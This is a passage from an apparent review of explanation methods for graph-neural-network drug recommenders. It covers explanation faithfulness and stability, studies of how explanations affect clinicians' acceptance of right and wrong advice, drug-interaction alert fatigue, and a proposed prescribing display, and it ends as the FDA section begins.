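When a self-explaining network receives only its own explanation, it often fails to find the same edges again, though it should if those were the edges it needed. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to message passing. The explanation weakens some edges, which changes the vectors of the nodes around them, and the network uses those vectors to score the edges. On graphs with known explanations, the scores of important edges stayed mostly the same, while those of some unimportant edges changed considerably.

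Tai and colleagues use the instability to correct the scores. If an edge scores $m_1$ the first time and $m_2$ the second, its corrected score is

$$\tilde{m} = \max\big(0,\; (1 - \eta\,|m_1 - m_2|)\,m_1\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that $\eta$ is 1, the edge to warfarin scores 0.70 and then 0.68, and the edge to lithium scores 0.90 and then 0.30. The corrected scores are about 0.69 for warfarin and 0.36 for lithium, so warfarin moves ahead. The second pass adds only 4–6% to the computing time.

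The correction depends on important edges being stable, which they may not be if training forces explanations to be very short. When Tai and colleagues pushed hardest for short explanations, important edges became unstable too, and accuracy fell from about 95% to 81%. Requiring each explanation to name a single interacting drug might cause the same problem.

Post hoc methods can also give different explanations when rerun on the same graph. Di Mauro and colleagues ran GNNExplainer five times on each graph from different random starting points, and the rankings were often only weakly correlated. Searching up to 16 times longer did not reliably fix this. In an interaction graph, drugs of the same class probably make the problem worse. If either felodipine or amlodipine is enough to preserve a prediction, one run may select felodipine and the next amlodipine, with equally good fidelity. A display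 could show the class instead, or only the drugs that recur across runs.

But agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is true to the model. The green node would pass Tai and colleagues' check, because the extractor picks it again when it is the only node left.

### Drugs with many interactions

Some attributions may partly reflect how well connected a node is. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) studied this in a network trained to recognize breast cancer from gene activity, using a map of associations between proteins. For each protein, they scored how strongly the attributions concentrated around it.

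With integrated gradients, the ranking of proteins by this score correlated at 0.72 with their ranking by number of connections. The number of connections explained only about 20% of the variation in the scores, so it affected the order much more than the exact values. It explained 8.5% of the variation for GNNExplainer and almost none for plain gradients.

Integrated gradients also tended to assign attribution to the neighbours of a hub (a highly connected node) instead of the hub itself. Around the cancer gene BRCA1, the average attribution was 0 for the gene, 0.047 for its direct neighbours, 0.022 two steps away and 0.0014 three steps away. If interaction graphs behave the same way, a drug could receive attribution mainly because it is a neighbour of warfarin.

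The model may rely on hubs, so a correlation with the number of connections isn't necessarily an error. If warfarin has 60 neighbours, its messages reach all of them, and it will appear in many explanations even where it hardly affects the order of the list. Each of those 60 drugs contributes only a sixtieth of the average that warfarin receives, so no single interaction is likely to explain much of warfarin's own score.

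Higgins and colleagues call for controls matched by number of connections. For ibuprofen, this means comparing the effect of its edge to warfarin with the effects of its edges to other drugs that have about as many interactions as warfarin. If the effects are all similar, the explanation reflects warfarin's many connections rather than a specific reason to avoid ibuprofen in a patient on warfarin.

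### Three different failures

Suppose the doctor of the man with gout reads that ibuprofen ranks below colchicine because it interacts with warfarin. The interaction is real, but the explanation may still misreport the model. The ranking may have come from the patient's age, in which case deleting the interaction edge from the graph would leave the ranking unchanged. The doctor can't detect this error from her knowledge of pharmacology, because the stated reason is medically sound. Detecting it requires a test on the model, and it is the only one of the three failures that fidelity measures are designed to detect.

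The explanation may also be true of a model that has learned a misleading pattern. Suppose the edge between ibuprofen and prednisolone raises prednisolone's score because one hospital routinely switched patients from the first drug to the second. Deleting the edge would lower prednisolone's rank, so the explanation is faithful, but the hospital's habit doesn't show that prednisolone works better. Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu (2025), in *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare*, warn that links between drugs and outcomes in medical records often reflect prescribing behaviour, and that recommenders trained on such records inherit the bias unless someone corrects it. For example, an explanation that named asthma would have been faithful to the models they cite, which rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because the hospitals in the training data had treated those patients more aggressively.

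Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose a test for this failure. They train a new network to concentrate on the parts of the graph that an explanation method considers important, then test it on data that differ systematically from the training data, where real causes should still predict the outcome. If the new network's balanced accuracy is 0.66 and an ordinary network's is 0.60, the method scores 10%. For a recommender, one could train the network on data from one hospital and test it on data from another. But this would not detect reliance on prescribing habits that both hospitals share, and it evaluates the explanation method as a whole, not the reason given for one patient.

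Finally, the recorded interaction may be wrong or clinically trivial. An edge between two classes of drugs may not apply to the particular drugs involved, and DSSDDI's data label two statins as synergistic. If such an edge moves the score, the explanation is still faithful to the model and will pass a fidelity test. Mesinovic and colleagues note that methods that incorporate medical knowledge inherit the weaknesses of their sources, and they advise treating biological networks as candidates for causal structure until experiments confirm them. The doctor is best placed to catch such errors, since she can look up the interaction and judge whether it matters for her patient. She can't do this for an interaction missing from the database, because the explanation has no edge to cite.

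### Can an imperfect explanation still find errors?

A developer might reply that an explanation can be useful without being entirely faithful. Ying and colleagues presented GNNExplainer partly as a way to find and correct a model's systematic mistakes before deployment. If an explanation shows the two statins and somebody notices the duplicate, it has helped, whether or not that edge decided the ranking.

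*GNNInterpreter* (2022) used a controlled test to confirm a suspicion raised by its explanations. The explanations of a network that sorted graphs by shape didn't quite match the true shapes, which suggested that the network was using a shortcut. The researchers then built graphs that contained the suspected shortcut but belonged to other classes. The network put a large portion of them in the wrong class, as would be expected if it relied on the shortcut.

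Supporting the reply for a drug recommender requires knowing how often such leads prove correct. A developer could add false interactions to the graph, retrain the model, and compare how many of them reviewers find when shown the explanations with how many they find when shown the same number of randomly chosen edges. The comparison should also include false alarms and the time spent on them. Without it, a few striking discoveries prove little, because an expert who looks at any list of interactions for long enough will probably find something wrong. The reply also applies better to developers, who can check a lead before acting on it, than to doctors, who may have to decide at once.

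### How to test one attributed drug

Di Mauro and colleagues recommend that every fidelity result state how the testers removed edges, which output they measured, for which target, and whether they removed one direction of an edge or both. For a claim such as "ibuprofen ranks below colchicine because of its interaction with warfarin", a test could go like this:

1. Write down the patient, the two drugs, the edge and the margin between their raw scores. Confirm that the model uses the interaction graph when it scores drugs. For SafeDrug, the test ends here, because it doesn't. If the claim is about the patient taking warfarin, change his record instead of the graph.
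2. Delete the edge in both directions, rerun the model for the same patient, and record the new margin and the whole list.
3. Restore the edge, set its messages to zero in both directions without changing any other weights, and record the same results.
4. Repeat both procedures for every other edge. In a graph with 448 edges, the complete set takes 896 runs. Compare the result for warfarin with those for drugs that have a similar number of interactions.
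5. Delete the edge together with ibuprofen's edges to drugs related to warfarin, in case one of them can take its place.
6. Remove a random tenth of the other edges and check whether deleting the warfarin edge still shifts the margin in the same direction. Do this 50 times. A result that depends on a few unrelated edges may not survive the next update of the database.
7. If the explanation method has a random element, run it at least five times and note how often it names warfarin.
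8. Look up the interaction in a clinical reference. Check that it applies to these two drugs and not just to their classes, and how serious it is.

The margin between V and W starts at −0.35. Deleting the edge between V and B changes it to +0.05, and silencing that edge's messages changes it to −0.05. The only other edge whose removal narrows the gap is the one between W and A, which brings the margin to −0.15 under either procedure. The display could therefore read: "The interaction with B is the largest single reason that V ranks below W. Without this interaction in the database, V would rank first." It would be wrong to add that B's message alone decided the order, because V still ranks below W when that message is silenced. If B's edge had no larger effect than comparable edges, the display should not name B.

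## Do such explanations help clinicians judge a suggestion?

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still leave a doctor no better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. None of the studies reviewed here gave prescribers a ranked list of drugs along with the interacting drugs behind it. In the closest experiment, medical experts judged new uses for existing drugs. Other experiments dealt with treatment advice or diagnosis. Explanations helped in some experiments, made no difference in others, and may have made wrong advice more persuasive in a few. The experiments measured different things, which makes their results seem to disagree more than they do.

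### Trust, agreement, accuracy and error detection

Researchers can ask doctors how much they trust a system, or count how often doctors agree with it, make the right final decision, or reject a wrong suggestion. High trust or agreement does not necessarily mean good decisions, because a doctor who accepts every suggestion will also accept the wrong ones.

Even accuracy can hide a failure to catch errors. If doctors simply accept or reject each suggestion, then

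$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a_{\text{right}} + (1-q)\,(1-a_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $q$ is the share of suggestions that are right, and $a_{\text{right}}$ and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ are the shares of right and wrong suggestions that doctors accept. Suppose three quarters of the suggestions are right. Without explanations, doctors accept 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% and 70%.

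| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 62.5% | 85% |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 75% |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 60% | 30% |

The explanations raise accuracy even though they halve the number of errors doctors catch. If only half the suggestions were right, the same explanations would lower accuracy from 65% to 60%. An experiment therefore has to report the acceptance rates for right and wrong suggestions separately. The gap between the two rates measures how well doctors distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones, and here it shrinks from 30 points to 20.

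### Experts judging new uses for old drugs

Huang and colleagues tested the path display of TxGNN, their drug-repurposing model, in a pilot with 12 experts: five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists. Each expert judged 16 predictions that a drug could treat a disease, of which 12 were correct. With explanations, the experts were 46% more accurate and 49% more confident, but took longer to decide. Eleven of the 12 experts considered the predictions and explanations valuable. Eight were unwilling to rely on the predictions without explanations.

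*Extending the Nested Model for User-Centric XAI*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, gives a fuller account and presents DrugExplorer, a tool for displaying such paths. It almost certainly reports the same experiment as the TxGNN pilot, because the number of participants, their average age, the 16 predictions and both percentages match. Each participant judged four predictions with each of four displays. One display showed only the model's confidence score. The other three added either a list of important neighbouring nodes, a piece of the graph, or a set of paths between drug and disease. GraphMask supplied the edge scores for all three explanations, so they differed only in presentation.

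| Display | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 54% | 2.4 | 18 |
| Neighbouring nodes | 54% | 2.7 | 93 |
| Piece of the graph | 67% | 3.2 | 92 |
| Paths | 79% | 3.5 | 58 |

The 46% rise in accuracy is relative. Participants made 48 judgments with each display, and got 26 right (54%) without an explanation and 38 right (79%) with paths. Someone who accepted every prediction would have got about 36 right, because three quarters of the predictions were correct.

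The published accuracy figures combine correct and wrong predictions, so they don't show whether the paths mostly made people more willing to accept predictions or made them excellent at finding errors. If each display had 36 correct predictions and 12 wrong ones, participants could have judged 38 correctly by accepting all the correct ones and rejecting only two of the wrong ones. They could also have done so by rejecting all 12 wrong ones and accepting 26 of the correct ones.

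The result for neighbouring nodes is the most relevant to explanations by interacting drugs, because these also take the form of a list of attributed neighbours. Participants shown neighbouring nodes took five times as long as with the prediction alone and were no more accurate. Wang and colleagues observed that the experts wanted to see how the drug and the disease were connected, and that many supplied a connection themselves when the display didn't show one. Two looked for nodes that appeared on both the drug's side and the disease's side. Others used what they already knew to decide whether the drug's neighbours were related to the disease. A doctor who sees "warfarin" listed beside ibuprofen would probably also supply a reason, and the model may never have used it.

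Three participants found it confusing to distinguish the display from real biology. Line thickness showed how important an edge was to the prediction, but was easy to misread as the strength of a biological relation. One participant preferred the piece of the graph during the tutorial, but after using all the displays said the paths gave the same information more directly. This change of preference is a good reason to distrust surveys in which doctors rate explanations they haven't worked with.

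Wang and colleagues found that all participants consulted their own knowledge first rather than trusting the predictions blindly. Some dismissed weak paths, such as one that linked a drug's protein to a disease's protein only through a shared part of the body. But when participants didn't know the drug or the disease, and so were least able to check the explanation, they judged the prediction by whether the explanation seemed medically relevant.

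Prescribing also differs from the task in the experiment, where participants judged whether a drug could treat a disease, without a specific patient to consider. The doctor treating the man with gout already knows that ibuprofen, colchicine and prednisolone all treat gout, and has to choose between them for a patient who takes warfarin. Two participants suggested using the tool for patients on several medicines, to show how one drug changes the activity of another, but the experiment didn't test this.

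Later work has also focused on drug repurposing. In *molIEreVIS*, Alnouri, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026) tested a display of evidence for new drug uses with three experts at the pharmaceutical company Boehringer Ingelheim. They collected comments and observations, which can improve a design but can't measure its effect on decisions. The two earlier tools they describe for explaining graph neural networks to experts, DrugExplorer and HypoChainer, are also for repurposing.

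### Wrong advice about antidepressants

An older experiment is closer to prescribing and reports the results for wrong advice separately. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictitious patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice, eight with a good recommendation and four with a bad one. Five experienced specialists had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as 0 (worst choice), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best), and a clinician's score was the rating of the drug they chose.

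The recommendations came with either no explanation or one of three kinds. The first was a placebo, which said only that the recommendation used the patient's diagnosis codes. The second listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation. The third gave prescribing rules that specialists had written, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients who can't sleep.

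| Explanation | Score with good advice | Score with bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts from the history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice and 0.356 with it, although the recommendations alone would have scored 0.667. Bad advice lowered the average to 0.299, while the improvement with good advice was small enough to be due to chance.

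Bad advice explained by facts from the history scored lowest, at 0.262, and this was the only type of explanation that scored significantly below no advice. The experiment did not show that these facts made the bad advice more persuasive, because it did not establish a difference between 0.262 and the 0.298 for bad advice without any explanation. The advantage of prescribing rules is equally uncertain.

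The four facts still closely resemble an irrelevant interaction. They were accurate statements about the patient, presented to clinicians as reasons for the recommendation, but no model had used them to choose a drug because Jacobs and colleagues had simulated the recommendations. The prescribing rules included contraindications, which gave clinicians more to check the recommended drug against.

The study also shows that trust and agreement can differ widely. Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar with it. Yet clinicians with greater familiarity tended to rate the recommendations as more useful, and their choices were slightly less accurate. Clinicians were about equally confident in their choices with good advice, bad advice and no advice, so they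 could not have relied on their confidence to detect errors.

All this took place online, using five basic patient descriptions in which only the name and age changed. Language models and clinicians' experience of them have changed a lot since 2021, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

### Physicians who followed meaningless labels

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice bad advice if they could see how their patients did. Participants treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half slightly sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered if given the drug and 20% if not, whichever label they had. The drug's true effectiveness was therefore 50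 (70 − 20) on the scale the physicians used.

The physicians learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. They still gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second.

In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so its effectiveness was zero. The physicians gave it to 78% of the patients with the favourable label and 37% of the rest, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. They did not notice that the labels were wrong or that the drug was useless.

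Vinas and colleagues measured physicians' opinions of AI in their first experiment. Neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their rating of this system's reliability predicted how they used the drug, although the researchers had expected those with a better opinion of AI to follow the labels more. Asking doctors whether they trust a recommender may therefore be of little help in predicting whether they will follow it.

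The experiments didn't vary the explanation, and because the disease was invented, the physicians lacked the knowledge they would normally use to question a label. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the system may have been reasonable for someone who knew nothing else, but argue that the recoveries should have changed the physicians' minds. The only evidence that the participants were doctors was their own statement online. Experience may not correct a drug recommender's mistakes. If it wrongly ranks colchicine low for some patients, their doctors will prescribe it less often and see fewer of the good results that would show the ranking was wrong.

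### Explanations that doctors like or accept

The news report *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study of which explanations people prefer in a clinical scenario. Physicians and people standing in for patients both valued causal and mechanistic explanations, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied than the physicians with counterfactual ones. The man with gout might therefore like to hear that ibuprofen would rank first if he didn't take warfarin, while his doctor might care more about how the two drugs cause bleeding. But people can prefer an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions, as the expert who first favoured the piece of the graph learned.

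The most relevant prescribing experiment among these studies, *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, measured how far doctors accepted a system's advice. 63 surgeons and physicians chose blood products for patients about to have surgery, before and after seeing the advice. They saw the result alone, with SHAP, or with a clinical explanation. SHAP uses the Shapley values described earlier to show how much each patient characteristic contributed to the result. The clinical explanation raised acceptance the most, and doctors who accepted more advice also reported more trust and satisfaction.

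This suggests that a sentence about pharmacology would persuade doctors more than a bare list of attributions. Being more persuasive is an advantage only if the drug recommendation is right. Acceptance alone can't show whether a clinical explanation helped doctors choose, because the explanation could have raised acceptance of good and bad advice equally.

Attributions may also make no difference. According to *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), British general practitioners who saw the output of a cancer-risk algorithm changed their inclination to refer a patient in 26% of cases and reversed their decision in 3%. The changes brought them closer to clinical guidelines. In a 2023 follow-up by Pálfi and colleagues, adding a chart of each risk factor's weight did not measurably improve the doctors' trust in the algorithm or their use of it.

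### Do explanations help experts catch errors?

More experiments have tested wrong advice in diagnosis than in prescribing. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes one led by Sarah Jabbour in 2023, in which 457 American clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used. Accurate explanations should have warned them that the model was relying on the wrong areas, but the explanations restored little of the lost accuracy.

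Training doctors to be critical of AI doesn't remove the problem either. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues recruited physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Bihorac reports that in one case, the recommendation named the wrong nerve disease and cited a test result the physicians had never received.

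The 44 physicians averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning with the flawed recommendations and 84.9% with the accurate ones. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, the errors lowered scores by about 23 points in each. The trial did not compare explanations, so it can't separate the effect of the reasons given from that of the wrong diagnosis itself. A test result that doesn't exist should be easier to catch than a real interaction that is irrelevant to the choice.

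A study led by Orson Xu, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, compared explanations. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, judged images of skin disease with help from an AI system, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that they saw the system's prediction and confidence either alone or with similar images, a heat map or a language model's explanation. The language model's explanations increased people's confidence even when the prediction was wrong, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. People often found vague explanations more convincing than specific ones.

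The physicians resisted wrong advice better than the laypeople, but they performed best with the prediction alone. This is strong evidence against adding an explanation merely because doctors ask for one. It applies less directly to drug recommendations, because doctors can look up an interaction in a handbook but have no similar way to check a heat map.

There is also good evidence that explanations can help. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave physicians radiology cases with different kinds of output from a language model. The physicians' diagnoses were 7.2 percentage points more accurate with step-by-step reasoning than with the plain output. A physician who can follow the steps can see where the reasoning fails, for example where a finding doesn't fit the proposed disease. A heat map has no steps to follow, which may explain why the two studies disagree, although they also differed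 in the task and the physicians. Naming a single interacting drug gives hardly any steps either. The closest equivalent for drugs would be an explanation that connects the interaction to the patient and compares the suggested drug with the alternatives.

### How a true interaction can support a wrong suggestion

Suppose the man with gout also has badly controlled diabetes, and colchicine would be the best choice for him. The system suggests prednisolone, which can raise his blood sugar. Its explanation is that ibuprofen interacts with warfarin. His doctor knows this is true or can confirm it within seconds. But the interaction is only a reason to avoid ibuprofen, not a reason to choose prednisolone over colchicine, and while she checks it she isn't thinking about his diabetes.

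A senior doctor interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* described the effect that a good reason has: "If it's a plausible explanation, then obviously I would have to rethink". That is sensible if plausible explanations come mostly with right suggestions. One can write this as

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid E)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{right})}{P(E \mid \text{wrong})}$$

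where $E$ means that the display cites a true interaction. If three quarters of suggestions are right, the odds before the doctor reads the explanation are 3 to 1. Suppose she assumes that a true interaction turns up twice as often with right suggestions as with wrong ones. The odds become 6 to 1, and her confidence rises from 75% to 86%.

But a display that draws on a large interaction graph can show a true interaction for almost any drug, so the last fraction is close to 1 and her confidence should stay at 75%. The extra 11 points come from her mistaken belief that the system could find a good reason only for a good suggestion.

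The experts who tried DrugExplorer could have seen a similar case. For Alzheimer's disease, the model behind it predicted orphenadrine and pergolide, two drugs used for Parkinson's disease. The paths showed real links between the drugs' target proteins and proteins associated with Alzheimer's. Wang and colleagues note that some studies advise against such drugs for Alzheimer's patients. The links were a reason to think the drugs affect the disease, but they could not show whether the drugs would help or harm patients.

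Showing an interaction can also help a doctor catch an error. If the system suggests ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin and the display shows that the two drugs interact, the doctor will probably reject the suggestion at once. A display that cites only interactions in the suggestion's favour will seldom reveal such a problem. Error detection therefore probably depends less on whether an explanation is shown than on whether it includes evidence against the suggested drug.

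### An experiment with prescribers

An experiment to test this would need a recommender that scores drugs using both the interaction graph and the patient's current medicines, which rules out SafeDrug and DSSDDI. The participants would be doctors and pharmacists who regularly prescribe for patients on several medicines. Each would choose one drug in each of 24 cases.

The recommender's first suggestion would be right in 12 cases and wrong in 12. A panel would rate every candidate drug beforehand, as in the antidepressant study, since several drugs may be acceptable. In half of the wrong cases, the interaction that most affected the ranking would reveal the error. In the other half, it would be true but irrelevant to the choice. Every participant would see six cases with each of these displays, in random order and with the cases rotated among the displays:

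1. The top-k list alone.
2. The list with the interaction that most affected the margin between the first two drugs. The researchers would confirm its effect by deleting the edge and silencing its messages.
3. The list with a real interaction that did not affect the margin, in the same wording. The researchers would tell participants about this afterwards.
4. The list beside an ordinary interaction check of the patient's medicines and the candidate drugs, with no claim about the ranking.

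The comparison would show that attributions are worth producing only if doctors did better with the second display than with both the third and the fourth. If they did as well with the third, a faithful explanation would help their decisions no more than a merely plausible one. If they did as well with the fourth, the benefit would come from information about interactions, which a hospital could get from software it already has.

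The main results would be the shares of right and wrong suggestions that doctors accept with each display. The researchers would also record the drug chosen, the time taken and the doctor's confidence, and ask about trust only at the end. Reviewers in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommend also testing explanations that include how uncertain the prediction is. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* similarly varies both explainability and reliability in diagnosis with a conversational system.

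Half of the participants should choose a drug before they see the list. In the skin-disease study, according to HospiMedica, people relied on the system more when they saw explanations before forming their own opinion. Their first choices would also show whether doctors who end up with the wrong drug were wrong from the start or changed their minds because of the system.

Doctors would soon become suspicious of a system that is wrong half the time, so they might catch more errors than they would in practice. Jacobs and colleagues tried to prevent this by labelling each recommendation as coming from a different model. A study could also show another group of doctors only two or three wrong suggestions among the 24, which is more realistic but requires many more participants.

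An experiment would need about 350 judgments of wrong suggestions per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in their acceptance from 40% to 30%. Each participant would provide three, so 120 participants would be enough if the judgments were independent. They aren't, because some doctors accept more suggestions than others and some cases are harder, so 200 participants would be safer. The DrugExplorer experiment had about 12 such judgments per display.

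## What does a clinician need in order to oversee such a system?

To oversee a drug recommender, a doctor has to be able to recognize a bad suggestion and reject it. If the system gives an interacting drug as the reason for a suggestion, she first has to judge the interaction. Suppose the man with gout takes verapamil for his blood pressure, besides his warfarin, and the system suggests colchicine. Verapamil slows the removal of colchicine from the body, and too much colchicine can be fatal. Colchicine may still be an option, but the doctor needs to know how large the risk is for a man with his kidney function and whether a smaller dose would be safe.

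### What prescribers and pharmacists ask about an interaction

*Information needs for making clinical recommendations about potential drug-drug interactions* (Romagnoli, Nelson and colleagues, 2017) draws on 92 papers and ten interviews to list 56 things people need to know to interpret an interaction. The patient's clinical status came up most often, in 50 sources, followed by the drugs' mechanisms of action in 45. Monitoring came up in 33, the dose in 28 and the interaction's clinical importance in 25. The people interviewed were mostly specialists who write or edit drug information. One editor wanted to include every well-supported interaction, while an adviser on alert systems wanted only those likely to do serious harm.

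Practising doctors and pharmacists have similar questions. For *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, researchers showed 20 of them in Australia the most frequent interaction alerts from a teaching hospital. The clinicians wanted the patient's history and test results on the same screen, advice on what to monitor, and the names of safer alternatives. They also wanted to know how likely harm was, and one pharmacist objected to the label "major" by asking, "it's major for who? For how many people?"

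The table compares these questions with what an attribution provides, supposing that the edge between colchicine and verapamil lowered colchicine's score by 0.01.

| Question | Answer for colchicine with verapamil | What the edge score adds |
|---|---|---|
| How serious is it? | It can cause severe poisoning | Nothing, since a dangerous interaction can have a tiny score |
| How does it work? | Verapamil slows the removal of colchicine | Nothing |
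| How good is the evidence? | Measurements of colchicine in the blood, and case reports | Nothing, if the graph treats all edges alike |
| Does it matter for this patient? | More so if his dose is high or his kidneys work poorly | Its effect on his ranking, but not on his risk |
| What should I do? | Usually lower the dose and watch for side effects, or choose another drug | Nothing |

An edge score measures how a program used an interaction. That isn't one of the 56 needs identified by Romagnoli and colleagues, who weren't studying recommenders. So even a perfectly faithful attribution doesn't answer the doctor's clinical questions.

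A clinician can answer more of them with a reference database, though databases disagree. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* ran the same 130 prescriptions through three databases. One rated 343 interactions as major and another only 64, although the second found more interactions in total (1,172 compared with 766). *Assessing Consistency of Drug-Drug Interaction-Related Information Across Various Drug Information Resources* found that one source classed 18 drug pairs as severe, but all the sources agreed on only two. A display should therefore name its database and the date of the entry. Where nobody knows how often an interaction causes harm, *A Minimal Information Model for Potential Drug-Drug Interactions* recommends writing "unknown", so that clinicians don't take a blank to mean the risk is low.

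The database with 343 major interactions recommended monitoring for 66% of all the interactions it found and avoiding the combination for only 4%. A recorded interaction is therefore usually a reason to take care rather than to choose another drug. A training penalty that counts every edge as a fault does not reflect this difference.

### Doctors override most interaction alerts

For decades, hospitals have used alerts to warn doctors when they prescribe two interacting drugs. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, calls override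 rates above 90% a robust finding, but such rates seem to be at the upper end of the range. Override rates can be high even for alerts that a hospital considers important. Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, examined over 16,000 alerts from a newly installed system and found that clinicians had overridden nearly 96%.

An override can be reasonable, since a doctor may know about the interaction and plan extra blood tests. "Will monitor" is among the most common reasons that clinicians enter, but it's also easy to click. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, which is too wide a range to say how many are dangerous.

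The Australian interviews give a better idea of why people stop reading alerts. One anaesthetist routinely prescribes anti-nausea drugs that can affect heart rhythm, and clicks past the same alerts almost daily. Others paid less attention if a patient had taken the combination for years without trouble, or if the text made the same general statement about a whole class of drugs. A hospital pharmacist said that "major" means less when every alert is marked that way.

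A list of attributed neighbours could have these faults to a greater degree. An irrelevant alert at least concerns drugs that the patient takes or is about to take, whereas many neighbours in the interaction graph are drugs the patient has never taken. A note beside a ranked list is also easy to ignore. In a hospital studied in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped 1% (517 of 52,146). The hospital reserved the stronger alerts for certain kinds of problem, so the form of the alert can't account for the whole difference, but the low rate for reminders suggests that passive text would have little effect.

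Getting doctors to accept more alerts wouldn't be enough to show a benefit either. Only five of the 44 studies measured clinical outcomes, and another systematic review, *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, describes the effect of interaction-checking software on patients as unproven.

### A display for one suggested drug

Suppose a hospital's recommender scores drugs using both the interaction graph and the patient's current medicines. For the man with gout, it ranks colchicine first, ahead of ibuprofen by a margin of 0.35. Suppose also that the effects on this margin add up, so that each number is the change in the margin if one influence were removed. A useful display would separate four kinds of information.

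| Part | What the doctor reads |
|---|---|
| Interactions with his current medicines, from a maintained database | Verapamil: serious. It raises colchicine levels. Lower the dose or choose another drug, with extra caution if his kidneys work poorly. Source and date. (Warfarin has its own entry.) |
| Interactions that affected the ranking, from the model | Ibuprofen–warfarin +0.12; ibuprofen–lithium +0.08 (he doesn't take lithium); colchicine–verapamil −0.01; all others +0.01. Colchicine would rank above ibuprofen even without all of these. |
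| Other main influences, from the model | Age +0.20; diagnoses +0.05; medicines on his record −0.10 |
| What the system doesn't know | No kidney test in the past year. The model doesn't use doses, non-prescription medicines or the severity of interactions. Nobody has tested it at this hospital. |

The interactions together contribute 0.20 to the margin, and the other influences contribute 0.15. An explanation that named only warfarin would be true of the model, but it would account for about a third of the margin and leave out age, which had a larger effect.

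Merging the first two parts into one list of interacting drugs could mislead the doctor. If the list were sorted by effect on the ranking, warfarin would come first, then lithium, which the patient doesn't take. Verapamil, the drug that requires the doctor to act, would be near the bottom with −0.01, and she might well take the small number for a small risk.

Sorting the merged list by severity would cause a different mistake. Verapamil would be at the top, under a heading that presents these drugs as the reasons for the ranking, even though it hardly affected the model's output. The doctor could conclude that the system had accounted for the danger and still put colchicine first, so the combination must be acceptable for this patient.

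The two lists are also updated at different times. A database publisher can add a new interaction overnight, while the model uses the graph it was trained on until somebody updates and retests it. If the lists were merged, the doctor would assume that the ranking reflected the new interaction.

Warfarin belongs in each of the first three parts of the display, so the wording has to make clear whether each mention refers to the medicine the patient takes, its edge to ibuprofen in the graph, or its entry in his record.

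Few doctors would read all this for every prescription, so the screen could show the database warning and the missing kidney test first, and the model's numbers only after a click. The missing test may be the most useful item, since the doctor can order the test before deciding on a dose.

### What the FDA asks for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include some software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document issued on January 29, 2026, explains which programs for health professionals fall outside the definition of a device. A program has to meet four criteria:

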